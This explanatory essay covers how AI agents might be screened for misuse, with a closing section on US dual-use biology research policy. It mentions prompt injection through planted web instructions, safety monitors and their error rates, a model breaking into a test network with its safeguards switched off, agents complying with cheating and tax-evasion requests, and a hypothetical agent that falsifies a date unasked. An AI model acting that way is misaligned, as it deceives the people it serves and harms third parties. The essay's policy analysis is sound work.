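# Screening autonomous agents for misuse when the capability itself is benign

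## What agents do and what misuse of them means

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps by choosing and carrying out actions, in software or in a physical machine. People use agents to write code, answer customers, book travel and look after computer networks. Some people also use them to defraud shops or break into networks, which mostly requires the same abilities to find a way around, make a plan and operate tools. Such an agent often has no separate dangerous part that a developer could remove, so the remaining option is screening, which means checking people, requests, purposes or actions to allow, refuse, delay or examine them further. Vehicle rental firms, exporters of electronics and funders of biological research all practised some form of screening before AI companies had to.

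### How an agent works

Most current agents consist of a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, and surrounding software that developers call scaffolding. The model produces text. The scaffolding turns certain pieces of that text into actions, such as opening a web page or running a command, and passes the result back to the model as more text. The model uses that result to choose the next action, and the process repeats. *Building effective agents*, a guide by the AI developer Anthropic, describes agents as typically just language models "using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". The loop ends when the agent finishes the task, needs an answer from the user, or reaches the developer's limit on the number of rounds.

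To return a pair of shoes for a user, an agent has to plan, navigate and use tools. Google previewed an agent for this task in May 2024, according to *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, a workshop report on agents and policy (Toner, Bansemer and colleagues, 2024). The user says only that the shoes should go back. The agent has to plan the steps because it needs the receipt to fill in the shop's return form, and the form to book a courier. It has to navigate a mailbox and a website that nobody has mapped for it, whereas a delivery robot would navigate physical space. Its tools are the mail search, the browser and the booking page. Each step depends on the result of the previous one. If the receipt shows that the return period has ended, the agent might write to customer service instead of filling in the form.

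Anthropic distinguishes agents, in which the model chooses the steps as it goes, from what it calls workflows, in which a programmer fixes them in advance. Much of an agent's usefulness comes from the model choosing the steps, but this also means that nobody can review and approve them beforehand.

There is no agreed line between agents and other software. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 widely used products and counted a product as an agent only if it could work with little supervision, pursue a high-level goal, change things in its surroundings and cope with vague instructions. In practice, it looked for at least three tool calls without step-by-step guidance and the ability to write to a computer as well as read from it. For misuse, the ability to change things matters most. Staufer and colleagues point out that a chatbot usually does harm when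 a person acts on its answer, whereas an agent can hack a website itself. The harm can also reach the physical world, because an agent without a body can still order goods or hire people online.

### What agents can do in December 2026

A capability is what a system can do, regardless of who directs it or why. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from more than 100 experts, gives a similar definition that also leaves out the user's purpose: the tasks a system can perform, and how competently, in specific conditions.

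Agents are usually measured by their time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that they complete half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, calculates this by estimating how long each test task takes a human expert and fitting a curve to the agent's successes and failures. Early in 2026 the longest measured horizon on software tasks was about five hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the next model at about 12 hours, with a very wide margin of error (5.3 to 66 hours) because few of the test tasks were long enough to tell strong models apart. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reported from METR's latest update that by November the newest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

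Those are mostly tasks with a checkable answer, and agents do worse on work that needs judgement. METR also asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met its standard for employees. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with those OpenAI and Google measured on their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

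This gap offers little reassurance about break-ins, because much of that work is easy to check, such as whether a machine responds or a password works. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that AI systems could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks without human help, which TechInformed reported under the headline *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans*, but that finding is now out of date. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the AI Security Institute, a British government research body, covers a simulated company network whose designers had left no deliberate way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, so the test measured the model's capability,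 not what a member of the public could get it to do. According to the institute's blog post on the test, the network also had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start.

### Misuse, accidents and disobedient agents

Misuse occurs when a person deliberately uses a system to cause harm. Bengio and colleagues call this malicious use and distinguish it from malfunctions, in which a system fails to operate as its developer or user intended. They count loss of control, where an AI system operates outside anyone's control, as a malfunction. For screening, it is better to distinguish blunders from disobedience as well, as the shoe example shows.

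A shop could receive the same return form, with the same false purchase date, for three different reasons. The agent that filled it in may have misread the receipt, which is an accident. In 2024, for example, Toner and colleagues asked an agent to reserve a particular book at a particular library branch, and it reserved the wrong book at the wrong branch. The agent may instead have changed the date because the true one would have blocked the refund, though its user never asked for that and would have objected. Researchers call a tendency of this kind misalignment. Finally, the user may have told the agent to enter the false date to get a refund they had no right to. That is misuse, and in this case the agent worked as its user intended.

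A more reliable agent would make the misreading rarer but the fraud easier. Developers can train an agent to refuse when a user tells it to lie. But if the user hands over a forged receipt without saying it is forged, the request looks like an ordinary return, and the agent has no reason to refuse it.

A stranger can plant instructions in a web page that someone else's agent will read, and the agent may then act against its own user. This still counts as misuse because a person intended the harm, but checking the user's identity would not stop it.

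### A lorry, a chip and a network inventory

Two customers each rent a lorry. Both show a driving licence, pay a deposit and sign the form, but one is moving house and the other intends to drive into a crowd. They use the same vehicle and the same skill, and both may keep to the speed limit all the way across town. Their actions differ only when the attacker turns towards the crowd, seconds before the harm. The attacker already had that intention at the rental desk, but the clerk had no way to see it.

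Makers of washing machines and makers of guided weapons can order the same ordinary computer chip, one that reads a sensor and adjusts a motor, from the same distributor, at the same price and with the same data sheet. The chip does the same arithmetic for both. Its uses begin to differ when a worker fixes it to a circuit board, which may happen months after the sale, in another country, after several honest traders have resold it. The lorry attack happens in public, but the seller of the chip may never learn where it went.

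The last example is an AI agent that a user asks to inventory the machines on a company network. The agent tries each address in turn, notes which ones respond, identifies the software and version each machine runs, and checks those versions against published lists of security flaws. An administrator wants the inventory so they can repair machines they might not have known about, while an intruder wants it to find the oldest, least repaired machine, which is the easiest way in. Both might type the same request, and the agent might send the same traffic and return the same table.

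Security specialists have different words for the two activities. The glossary of Bengio and colleagues defines penetration testing as a simulated attack by authorised experts or AI systems to find and fix weaknesses, and reconnaissance as gathering information about a target before a real attack. The definitions differ in whether the activity is permitted and what follows it. Permission is settled before the agent sends its first message, but it is set out in a contract or a job description and can't be seen in the traffic. The next step is easier to see. The administrator asks for help with repairs, while the intruder asks for a way into the weakest machine, or takes the table elsewhere and asks for nothing more. An employee who is entitled to make the inventory and then sells it to a criminal acts no differently from honest colleagues until the sale.

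Agents are easier to screen than the lorry or the chip in one respect. The rental firm hands over the lorry and the distributor ships the chip, but a company that runs an agent on its own computers takes part in every round of the loop and can keep a record of it. The company loses this advantage when users run a model on their own machines.

### Where a check can be made

Someone who wants to stop the harmful user can step in at the capability, the person, the stated purpose, the conduct or the target.

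| Place of the check | Rented lorry | Computer chip | Network inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Limit the lorry's size or speed | Sell only weaker chips | Train the agent not to scan networks |
| Person | Driving licence, payment card, watchlist | Name and owners of the buying firm | Identity and employer of the account holder |
| Stated purpose | "I'm moving house" | Written statement of the end use | "I run this network" |
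| Conduct | Route and manner of driving | Odd orders, resale, roundabout shipping | Requests and actions over the whole task |
| Target | Bollards around the crowd | Defences of whatever the weapon is aimed at | Logins, alarms and locked-down machines |

A check at the capability differs from the other checks because it treats all users alike. If an administrator and an intruder need the same scan, an agent that cannot scan fails them both, and whether that loss is acceptable depends on how far the capability counts as benign. A barrier at the target also treats all users alike, but it leaves honest users their tools. The target's defenders may have little else to rely on, since most of the agents that Staufer and colleagues studied do not disclose by default to outsiders that they are AI.

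Checks on a user's identity, purpose and conduct are meant to distinguish harmful users from legitimate ones, and each has an obvious weakness. Verifying identity does little to catch a first offender. A purpose is easy to invent unless someone checks it against a fact the user doesn't control, such as confirmation from the network owner. Conduct is harder to fake because a harmful user must at some point do the harmful thing, but by then it may be too late to stop them, as it nearly always is with the lorry.

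### How good a check is

Judging how well a check separates intruders from innocent users requires three proportions. A monitor is a separate system that reads an agent's requests and actions and flags suspected misuse. For a monitor that watches requests for network inventories, the hit rate is the share of intruders' requests that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of innocent requests that it flags. The base rate is the share of all requests that come from intruders, which doesn't depend on the monitor.

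A hit rate is close to meaningless without a false positive rate, though people often quote it alone. A monitor that flags every request has a perfect hit rate. Setting a monitor to flag more requests generally raises both rates, so someone has to decide how many administrators to inconvenience for each additional intruder caught.

If intruders and administrators send identical inventory requests and their agents take identical actions, any rule based only on requests and actions will flag both groups equally often, however it is tuned. Its hit rate will equal its false positive rate, so the monitor will do no better than flagging requests at random. To do better, it needs information that differs between the two groups, such as proof of permission or the request that follows the inventory.

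Human reviewers most want to know how likely it is that a flagged user is guilty, which depends on the base rate as well as these two rates. When misuse is rare, most flagged users can be innocent even if the monitor seems accurate. The base rate is also the hardest of the three to measure. A developer can measure the other two on test cases it has written and labelled itself, but the base rate depends on what real users intend, and many who intend harm go unnoticed. Bengio and colleagues found that systematic data on the frequency and severity of AI-related harms remained limited for most risks, so a provider setting a monitor's threshold is partly guessing.

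## When a capability counts as benign

A capability is benign if its uses are overwhelmingly lawful and its harmful uses need no separate, recognisable ability. An ability is separate if a developer or seller could withhold it and still give honest users nearly everything they need. The definition does not depend on how severe the harm is. People commit murder with kitchen knives, but cutting is still a benign capability because nearly everyone who uses a kitchen knife is preparing food, and a murderer needs only the same cutting ability as a cook.

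"Dual use" is a looser term for anything with both beneficial and harmful uses, and official definitions differ. *Double-edged tech*, a policy brief from the Centre for Future Generations, contrasts the usual export-control definition, which covers items with both civilian and military uses, with a broader American definition for pathogen research. The term covers most benign capabilities, but also many technologies that aren't benign.

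### Six cases

| Capability | Are nearly all uses lawful? | Does harm need a separate ability? | Benign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting with a kitchen knife | Yes | No | Yes |
| Carrying loads by lorry | Yes | No | Yes |
| Planning a route | Yes | No | Yes |
| Scanning a network | Depends on the count | No | Usually |
| Making a virus spread more easily | Probably | Yes | No |
| Operating a web browser | Yes | For a few harms | Mostly |

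The knife, the lorry and the route planner are easy to classify as benign. A burglar who wants the quickest way out of town uses the route planner the same way a commuter does.

Network scanning is harder to classify. An intruder needs no ability to scan a network that an administrator doesn't also need, but whether nearly all scanning is lawful depends on whether one counts people or scans. Most people who scan networks may well be looking after them, but a single intruder with a script can scan millions of addresses in a day. A narrower capability, such as scanning a network after its owner has confirmed the request, is easier to classify.

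A low rate of misuse is not enough to make a capability benign. Nearly all users of a method for making a virus more contagious may be honest, since few people outside a laboratory could carry it out. The method still isn't benign, because most work on viruses, such as diagnosing infections or reading genomes, doesn't require it, and a reviewer can recognise it in a research plan. Official definitions of dual-use research specifically include work that makes viruses more contagious.

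Operating a web browser involves several capabilities. Reading pages, clicking links and filling in forms are benign. But an agent might also be able to solve the CAPTCHAs that websites use to keep automated visitors out, or to run 200 accounts at once as 200 different people. Few honest users need either, and a developer could leave them out. Whether a capability counts as benign therefore depends on how finely one divides it, and the sensible unit to assess is the smallest part that a developer could withhold.

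Anyone who applies the definition also needs a list of the capability's harmful uses. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that most organisations do not systematically compile one. Some capabilities probably look benign only because nobody has tried hard to think of ways to misuse them.

### The argument for leaving the capability alone

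The case for screening users, and not restricting what a system can do, runs as follows.

1. Harmful and innocent tasks use the same capability.
2. Restricting that capability therefore takes value from innocent users too.
3. The innocent value is far larger than the harm.
4. So governance should act on users, purposes and conduct.

Harmful and innocent tasks often plainly use the same capability, as with the network inventory. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) notes that even a request for the most effective ways to hack a network can come from a security professional.

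But a capability can be benign at one level and not at a higher one, because causing harm may take more skill than most honest work does. An administrator's inventory takes modest skill. Breaking into a well-defended network without help, as GPT-6.2 Astra did in the AI Security Institute's test, takes far more, and few people outside professional security testing have a lawful need for it. AI developers' own safety policies depend on such differences in level. Bengio and colleagues found that most of these policies concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, advanced cyber capabilities and advanced autonomous behaviour. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, the policies typically set thresholds at which a developer may pause a model's release or further development.

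Harm may also need an unusual combination of abilities. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the American standards agency, describes public harms as often resulting from a chain of tasks, only some of which a model helps with. Finding out who works in a firm's accounts department, writing a friendly email and building a login page are all ordinary office tasks. Together they can make a spear-phishing attack, in which a message tailored to one person tricks them into giving up a password, but the same tasks can also help produce a staff newsletter. A developer can base restrictions on a combination only when honest users rarely need it, and they constantly need to combine office tasks like these.

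It is harder to deny that restriction burdens innocent users, but the burden can be small if the restriction is partial. Anderljung and Hazell discuss a drug-discovery program called MegaSyn, which normally avoids molecules it predicts to be toxic. In 2021 two researchers reversed that preference by swapping a 1 and a 0. Within hours, on a 2015 laptop, the program had listed over 40,000 toxins, some predicted to be deadlier than known chemical weapons. The harmful use required no separate ability. Anderljung and Hazell still see room for a partial restriction. The owner could run the program on its own computers, block any result above a set toxicity, and let researchers who need such results apply for them.

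Developers can also limit the capability earlier. OpenAI removed violent and sexual pictures from the training data of its image generator DALL-E 2. NIST's list of safeguards includes "unlearning", or altering a trained model to remove particular knowledge.

Partial restriction works for MegaSyn because a program can estimate a molecule's toxicity as a number. Harm in text and pictures can seldom be measured this way. DALL-E 2 blocked a request for a picture of Joe Biden announcing a campaign in a funny hat, while Anderljung and Hazell point out that a user could get round a ban on violent images by asking for a horse lying in a puddle of red liquid. Spear phishing is even harder to restrict, since the message may read exactly like honest marketing. Even the MegaSyn proposal involves screening people, because someone has to decide which researchers may see the blocked results. For most benign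 capabilities, partial restriction is likely to end up as a form of user screening.

### Weighing misuse against use

Whether innocent value really is far larger than the harm is a question of quantities, and Anderljung and Hazell offer a way to set it out. They call the problem the Misuse-Use Tradeoff: nearly every attempt to stop harmful uses also hinders good ones. They assess an intervention by multiplying two ratios, which in symbols come to

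$$\frac{\text{harm prevented}}{\text{value lost}}=\frac{M\,h}{U\,v}\times\frac{t\,e_M}{f\,e_U}$$

*M* is the number of misuses, *h* is the average harm of each, *U* is the number of innocent uses, and *v* is their average value. These four form the value ratio, which compares total harm with total benefit before anyone intervenes. In the other fraction, the targetedness ratio, *t* is the intervention's hit rate, *f* is its false positive rate, *e<sub>M</sub>* is the share of the harm it removes from the misuses it catches, and *e<sub>U</sub>* is the share of the value it removes from the innocent uses it catches by mistake. A result above 1 means that the harm the intervention prevents is greater than the value it destroys, leaving aside the cost of running it.

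Suppose, using invented figures, that agents make a million network inventories a year for honest administrators, each worth $50, and 100 for intruders, who each do $100,000 of damage. The harm is $10 million and the benefit is $50 million, so the value ratio is 0.2. A ban on scanning stops both groups equally, so its targetedness ratio is 1, and it prevents $0.20 of harm for every dollar of benefit lost. A monitor that catches 60% of the intruders and wrongly refuses 3% of the administrators has a targetedness ratio of 20 and prevents $4 of harm per dollar lost. If the refused administrators can prove they have permission and get the inventory a day later, losing only a tenth of its value, the monitor prevents $40 of harm per dollar lost.

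These numbers favor screening users, but they change greatly if one of the 100 intruders does $1 billion of damage. The value ratio is then about 20, and even the ban prevents about $20 of harm per dollar lost. The monitor's ratio is still much better, but ratios are a poor guide to choosing between the two. The ban saves about $960 million after costs, while the monitor that refuses outright saves about $604 million on average because it has a 40% chance of missing the intruder who does the $1 billion of damage.

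Some laws address rare harms of that size. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that California and New York define catastrophic risk by the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. The paper proposes setting misuse limits by expected harm, which means multiplying each possible harm by its probability. But the absence of past disasters is weak evidence about the probability of a future one. This hardly matters for a kitchen knife, because one attacker can reach only so many people with it, but an intruder can point the same software agent at thousands of networks.

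### When nobody can see the use

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion follows only if someone can observe the users, their purposes or their conduct. Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer to act late, when more facts are available, but they accept restrictions on capability where later measures would fail. Their example is nuclear weapons, which governments try to stop from spreading because defence is difficult and retaliation is a terrible remedy. They see the same reasoning behind American export controls on AI chips, whose eventual use the seller can't track.

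The closest AI case to this is a model with open weights, where the developer publishes the numbers that make up the trained model and anyone can run it out of the developer's sight. Users can also remove safeguards. In early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, they could switch off the safety filter by deleting a few lines of code. NIST warns that once weights are widely available, the options for withdrawing them or preventing further changes are severely limited. The developer therefore has to take any steps to address the capability before release.

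This objection doesn't reduce what legitimate users lose under restriction, since an administrator loses as much from an open model that can't scan as from a closed one. But where no one can screen users, the only options are to restrict the capability or rely on whatever defences the targets have. The choice then depends on how much harm the release would add.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm a person could do with a system beyond what they could do with tools already available. NIST's draft, which is voluntary, applies only to this additional risk. It recommends that a developer first describe who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks they would have to complete, and which of those tasks the model would help with. The developer should then estimate the likelihood and size of the harm and compare the result with what the same people could do using other models or digital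 tools.

Free network scanners have existed for decades, so an agent that only runs one adds little to what a skilled intruder can do. Refusing would neither prevent much harm nor hinder administrators much, because both intruders and administrators could use another program. But NIST also tells developers to consider whether a model makes malicious activity cheaper, more frequent or larger in scale, and how many malicious people there are. An agent that runs the scan, explains the results and carries out the next step could enable someone with a grudge but no training to break into a network. If enough new intruders emerge this way, the added risk to society may be considerable even if the agent gives each existing criminal negligible help.

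Whether a capability counts as benign depends on the baseline it is compared with. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a study of company policies by the AI governance research centre GovAI, lists several baselines: human performance, the state of the world in an earlier year such as 2023, or the company's own previous model. It also found that some companies have begun comparing themselves with rivals. Their policies allow them to weaken their safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly capable model with weaker ones. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers are inconsistent about whether their baseline includes the AI models already available.

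Measuring a new model's risk only against models already on the market can hide a large increase. If ten successive models each add 5% to the risk left by the one before, every developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk, but the total will have grown by 63%. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects to the practice for this reason, calling it "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy" for open-weight releases. The risk can also change after release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that other people can train an open model further and weaken its protections, and recommends new tests after any material change in, among other things, a model's tools or its abilities as an agent.

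Comparing a capability with existing tools is still the right way to judge what one refusal or one release would change. But this comparison can't establish whether the total risk is acceptable. A fixed baseline, such as the world before capable AI, is much safer for that purpose.

### Whether tools are neutral

People who defend benign capabilities often say that the tool is neutral and only its user can be good or bad. The philosopher Joseph Pitt defends a careful version of this view in his 2014 essay *"Guns Don't Kill, People Kill"*, where he argues that artefacts do not contain values. If someone claims that a bridge embodies its builder's prejudice, Pitt asks where in the bridge the prejudice is. He argues that an inspector will find stone and steel, and that the values belong to the people who built the bridge or use it.

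Langdon Winner had argued the opposite in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). His most famous example is the low overpasses on the roads to Long Island's beaches. In the account he relied on, the planner Robert Moses wanted to keep out poor and black visitors, who depended on public transport, so he had the overpasses built too low for buses. They would keep these visitors out even after Moses died, whatever later drivers wanted. Historians have since disputed the story, partly because buses were banned from those roads anyway. Winner also argued that some technologies require a particular kind of authority, as the atomic bomb requires a strict chain of command.

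Pitt can accept all the facts about a low bridge and deny only that the concrete contains a value, so much of the dispute is about what it means to "have" a value. His reply leaves intact the part of Winner's argument that matters for screening, which is that a design can make some uses easier than others regardless of what any particular user intends. A product with a benign capability may therefore still not be neutral. For example, two agents may operate a browser equally well, but only one keeps a record and asks for confirmation before it spends money. The neutrality of browsing doesn't excuse the developer who left those safeguards out of the other.

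### When the tool replaces an accomplice

Many frauds and thefts are too much work for one person, so anyone planning them has had to recruit accomplices. Unlike a knife, an accomplice can refuse to help and can also report the plan to the police. An agent can do some of an accomplice's work. Whether this makes crime easier depends partly on whether agents refuse as often as people do.

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tested this in a series of experiments. In one, 390 people each wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for a machine to report the results of die rolls on their behalf. Higher reported numbers earned more money, up to six cents a roll, so lying brought a small reward. Another 975 people then played the human agents and received a bonus for following the instructions.

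Nearly all human and machine agents complied with instructions to be honest. But people carried out requests to cheat as much as possible 42% of the time, compared with 93% for the language model GPT-4, according to *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research. The gap remained when machines received the instructions meant for people and people received those meant for machines.

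The researchers repeated the test with a tax game. Participants earned money by sorting numbers, then had to declare their earnings, knowing that 35% of what they declared would go to the Red Cross. Human agents followed 26% of the instructions to declare nothing, while GPT-4 followed 61%. GPT-4 complied less often than it had in the die-roll test, perhaps because tax evasion is easier to recognise as wrong than a false die roll.

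Warnings had limited effect. Köbis and colleagues tried three messages on four models: a general reminder that dishonesty is unfair, a statement that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and an outright ban on misreporting. They placed each message either in the system's standing instructions or at the end of the user's request. GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating in every case. The three newer models, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, mostly kept cheating unless the ban came at the end of the request. A provider could add such a ban automatically, but it would have to know the task in advance and write a rule for it, which is not feasible for an agent that people use for all kinds of tasks.

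The experiments are limited evidence about misuse because little money was at stake, the human agents were strangers working online, and the models are now old. The requests for full cheating were also meant to be understood as such, whereas a real criminal would often tell a human or machine accomplice only part of the plan. Newer tests suggest that the problem persists. In *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a benchmark in which a risky request follows ordinary office work, agents produced the harmful result in 44.4% of the cases judged.

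Two further experiments, with 597 and 801 participants, looked at the people giving the orders. In the first, some participants reported their own die rolls and others had to delegate the job to a simple program. About 95% of those who reported for themselves were honest, compared with about 75% of those who had to write out which number the program should report for each roll. When people instead chose example data for the program to learn from, about half were honest. When they only had to set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15% chose accuracy. The second experiment let people decide whether to delegate, and those who did behaved similarly.

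Winner's argument predicts this kind of effect, since the payoffs were the same throughout and only the means of giving orders differed. Köbis and colleagues' explanation is that people find it morally easier to cheat when they don't have to spell out the cheating. Participants who wrote their instructions in ordinary language asked for about as much cheating from a human agent as from a machine in the die game, and only slightly more from the machine in the tax game, so the study did not find that people are generally more dishonest towards machines.

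The dial is the more troubling result for screening. If a user has to spell out a fraud, a monitor could flag the request and the agent could refuse it, but a request for only the largest refund or the highest profit could also come from an honest customer. The user making it may not have decided how much dishonesty they are prepared to accept.

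## Dual-use research policy and its lists of dangerous work

American biologists and officials have spent more than twenty years trying to identify the small amount of dangerous work within a large and useful science, mainly by using a list. Each entry names a kind of experiment and sometimes the microbes it applies to. Any project that matches an entry goes to reviewers, who can approve, change or stop it. They assess the work itself, before anyone knows who might misuse the results.

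### Seven experiments of concern

In 2004 a committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink published the National Academies' *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, usually known as the Fink report. Several experiments had recently caused alarm, including an Australian team's engineered mousepox virus and an American team's synthetic poliovirus. The committee found that existing rules protected laboratory workers and their surroundings from accidents but did nothing about deliberate misuse. Nor did any body have the authority to weigh a proposed experiment's potential for misuse before it began. The committee wanted reviewers to look at any experiment that would:

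1. show how to make a vaccine ineffective
2. confer resistance to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs
3. make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent
4. make a pathogen spread more easily
5. change the range of species a pathogen infects
6. help a pathogen escape diagnosis or detection
7. enable the use of a biological agent or toxin as a weapon

The committee proposed review rather than prohibition because most research on harmful microbes is about what makes them harmful. Someone designing a vaccine needs to know how a pathogen might evade the vaccine, so a ban would have hindered defence against the same diseases. The committee also thought the judgement depended too much on the details of each case for a regulation to settle it in advance, and warned that expertise in one field might not be enough to judge results in another. It proposed giving the first review to the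 roughly 400 biosafety committees that already checked genetic engineering at universities and companies.

It acknowledged that the list covered only microbes, and that the scheme would not stop a determined individual and would give little protection unless other countries adopted something like it.

### "Directly misapplied"

The Fink report led to the creation of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts who advise the American government. In 2007 the board defined "dual use research of concern" as research that, on current understanding, "can be reasonably anticipated" to provide knowledge, products or technologies that could be "directly misapplied by others" to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or equipment. The government's 2012 definition, which Patterson (2012) presented to university research administrators, raised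 the threshold to "a significant threat with broad potential consequences".

According to Patterson's slides, the definition is so narrow because most life science could conceivably count as dual use, in that it might produce information somebody could eventually misuse. The definition is narrow largely because of the word "directly". Copying DNA, growing cells, reading genomes and editing genes all contribute to dangerous experiments, but also to nearly every harmless one. Before a better method of copying DNA can hurt anyone, a person has to choose a pathogen, decide what to change about it and carry out the work. A reviewer of the copying method can't anticipate any of those choices.

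The lists omit general methods because their presence in a project is almost no evidence of danger, even though a weapon-maker would need them. These methods are benign capabilities in the sense already defined. If the lists had included them, biosafety committees would have had to review almost all of molecular biology and would have had less time for the few projects that worried them.

The words "by others" restrict the definition to what people other than the researcher could do with the results, and the researcher is presumed honest. The definition therefore doesn't help tell dishonest users from honest ones, which is the usual difficulty with agents.

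### The bird flu papers

The definition had its most public test in late 2011. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it passed through the air between ferrets, which often stand in for humans in flu research. The board decided that both manuscripts met the criteria for concern. According to NIH's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication*, the board then made the unprecedented recommendation that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the data that would let others repeat the experiments. Butler and Ledford reported in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* that the board feared not only terrorism but also accidents, because full publication might lead more laboratories to work on the viruses.

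American officials hoped to give the missing details privately to scientists with a legitimate need, but had no working channel for this when the revised papers came back in March 2012. Meanwhile, leading flu researchers had agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days, and the pause lasted about a year.

The board then reversed itself. NSABB (2012) unanimously recommended full publication of Kawaoka's paper and, by 12 votes to 6, publication of Fouchier's after further revision. NIH's *NSABB Review of Revised H5N1 Manuscripts* (2012) attributes the change to clearer information in the manuscripts, the views of more influenza specialists, unpublished data on the spread of the disease, and security briefings. Medical Xpress' *U.S. gives green light to publish controversial bird flu research* (2012) reported that the government accepted the advice in April.

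The experiments had not changed between the autumn and March. The definition had identified two papers that warranted debate, but it couldn't settle that debate, and a third of the board still disagreed about one of them at the end. The review also took place after the viruses had been made, when publication was the only thing left to control. The Fink committee had wanted reviewers to see such experiments before they began.

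### From lists of microbes to predicted consequences

The day before the board's reversal, the government had issued its first policy with formal lists. A federally funded project came under review if it both used one of 15 agents and toxins, including the anthrax bacterium, Ebola virus and H5N1, and could be expected to produce one of seven effects. These effects closely resembled the Fink committee's seven. A companion policy in 2014 made research institutions responsible for identifying such projects.

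Requiring two matches kept the number of reviews small, and any researcher could tell within a minute whether a project used a listed agent. But the policy did not cover work that made an unlisted virus more contagious, and the list of 15 agents included no coronaviruses.

In 2014 the government paused funding for certain experiments on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. The 2017 guidance that followed replaced the list of viruses with a definition. It covered enhanced versions of pathogens likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and likely to cause serious illness or death, and it sent proposals to create them to a federal panel. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, relayed critics' complaint that the panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them. The panel never saw American-funded work on SARS-like coronaviruses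 in Wuhan, because health officials said it did not meet the definition, which critics disputed. Applying the definition requires predicting how a virus that doesn't exist yet will behave, and the people who know most about it are usually the researchers applying for the funding.

A 2024 policy combined the two approaches, with a longer list of agents and a category for pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. Congressional Research Service's *Global Pandemics* (2025) gave its effective date as 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order on "dangerous gain-of-function research" that told officials to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. Stanford EHS's *Dual Use Research of Concern*, a university guidance page, reproduces the definition of such research. It covers research on an infectious agent or toxin that could cause disease "by enhancing its pathogenicity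 or increasing its transmissibility", if the research could have significant consequences for society and seeks or achieves one of several listed outcomes.

### The rules in December 2026

The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), arrived on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. It prohibits federal funding for work on biological agents if the work "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes and "could result in significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes largely repeat those of 2012 and include greater transmissibility, resistance to treatment, a changed range of hosts and the re-creation of an extinct agent.

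The new policy drops the old list of 15 agents but keeps the list of outcomes. A "biological agent" is now any microorganism, infectious material or biologically derived toxin capable of harming living things, supplies or the environment. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes this as a move from a limited list of pathogens to the potential consequences of research. The requirement of serious consequences now has to limit the policy's scope, as the list of agents used to.

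Before applying for federal money, the lead researcher decides whether the project meets or might meet the definition, and attests to the answer in writing. A project might meet the definition if experts would expect the outcome it describes with "a non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. If the project might meet it, the researcher and a review committee at the institution write an initial analysis of risks and benefits. If an agency is considering funding the project, they then write a full assessment and a plan for changing the experiment so that it can't produce a prohibited result. A single national review body then makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days.

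The national body may audit up to a quarter of the "no" declarations each year. This is a sensible way to address the weakness of the 2017 system, in which the panel saw only what others chose to refer. Researchers whose work unexpectedly falls under the policy must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. If they fail to report it, they can lose up to five years of federal life-science funding.

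Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their committees. The May 2025 order's suspension of potentially dangerous projects continues until agencies have issued their guidance and the review system is in place.

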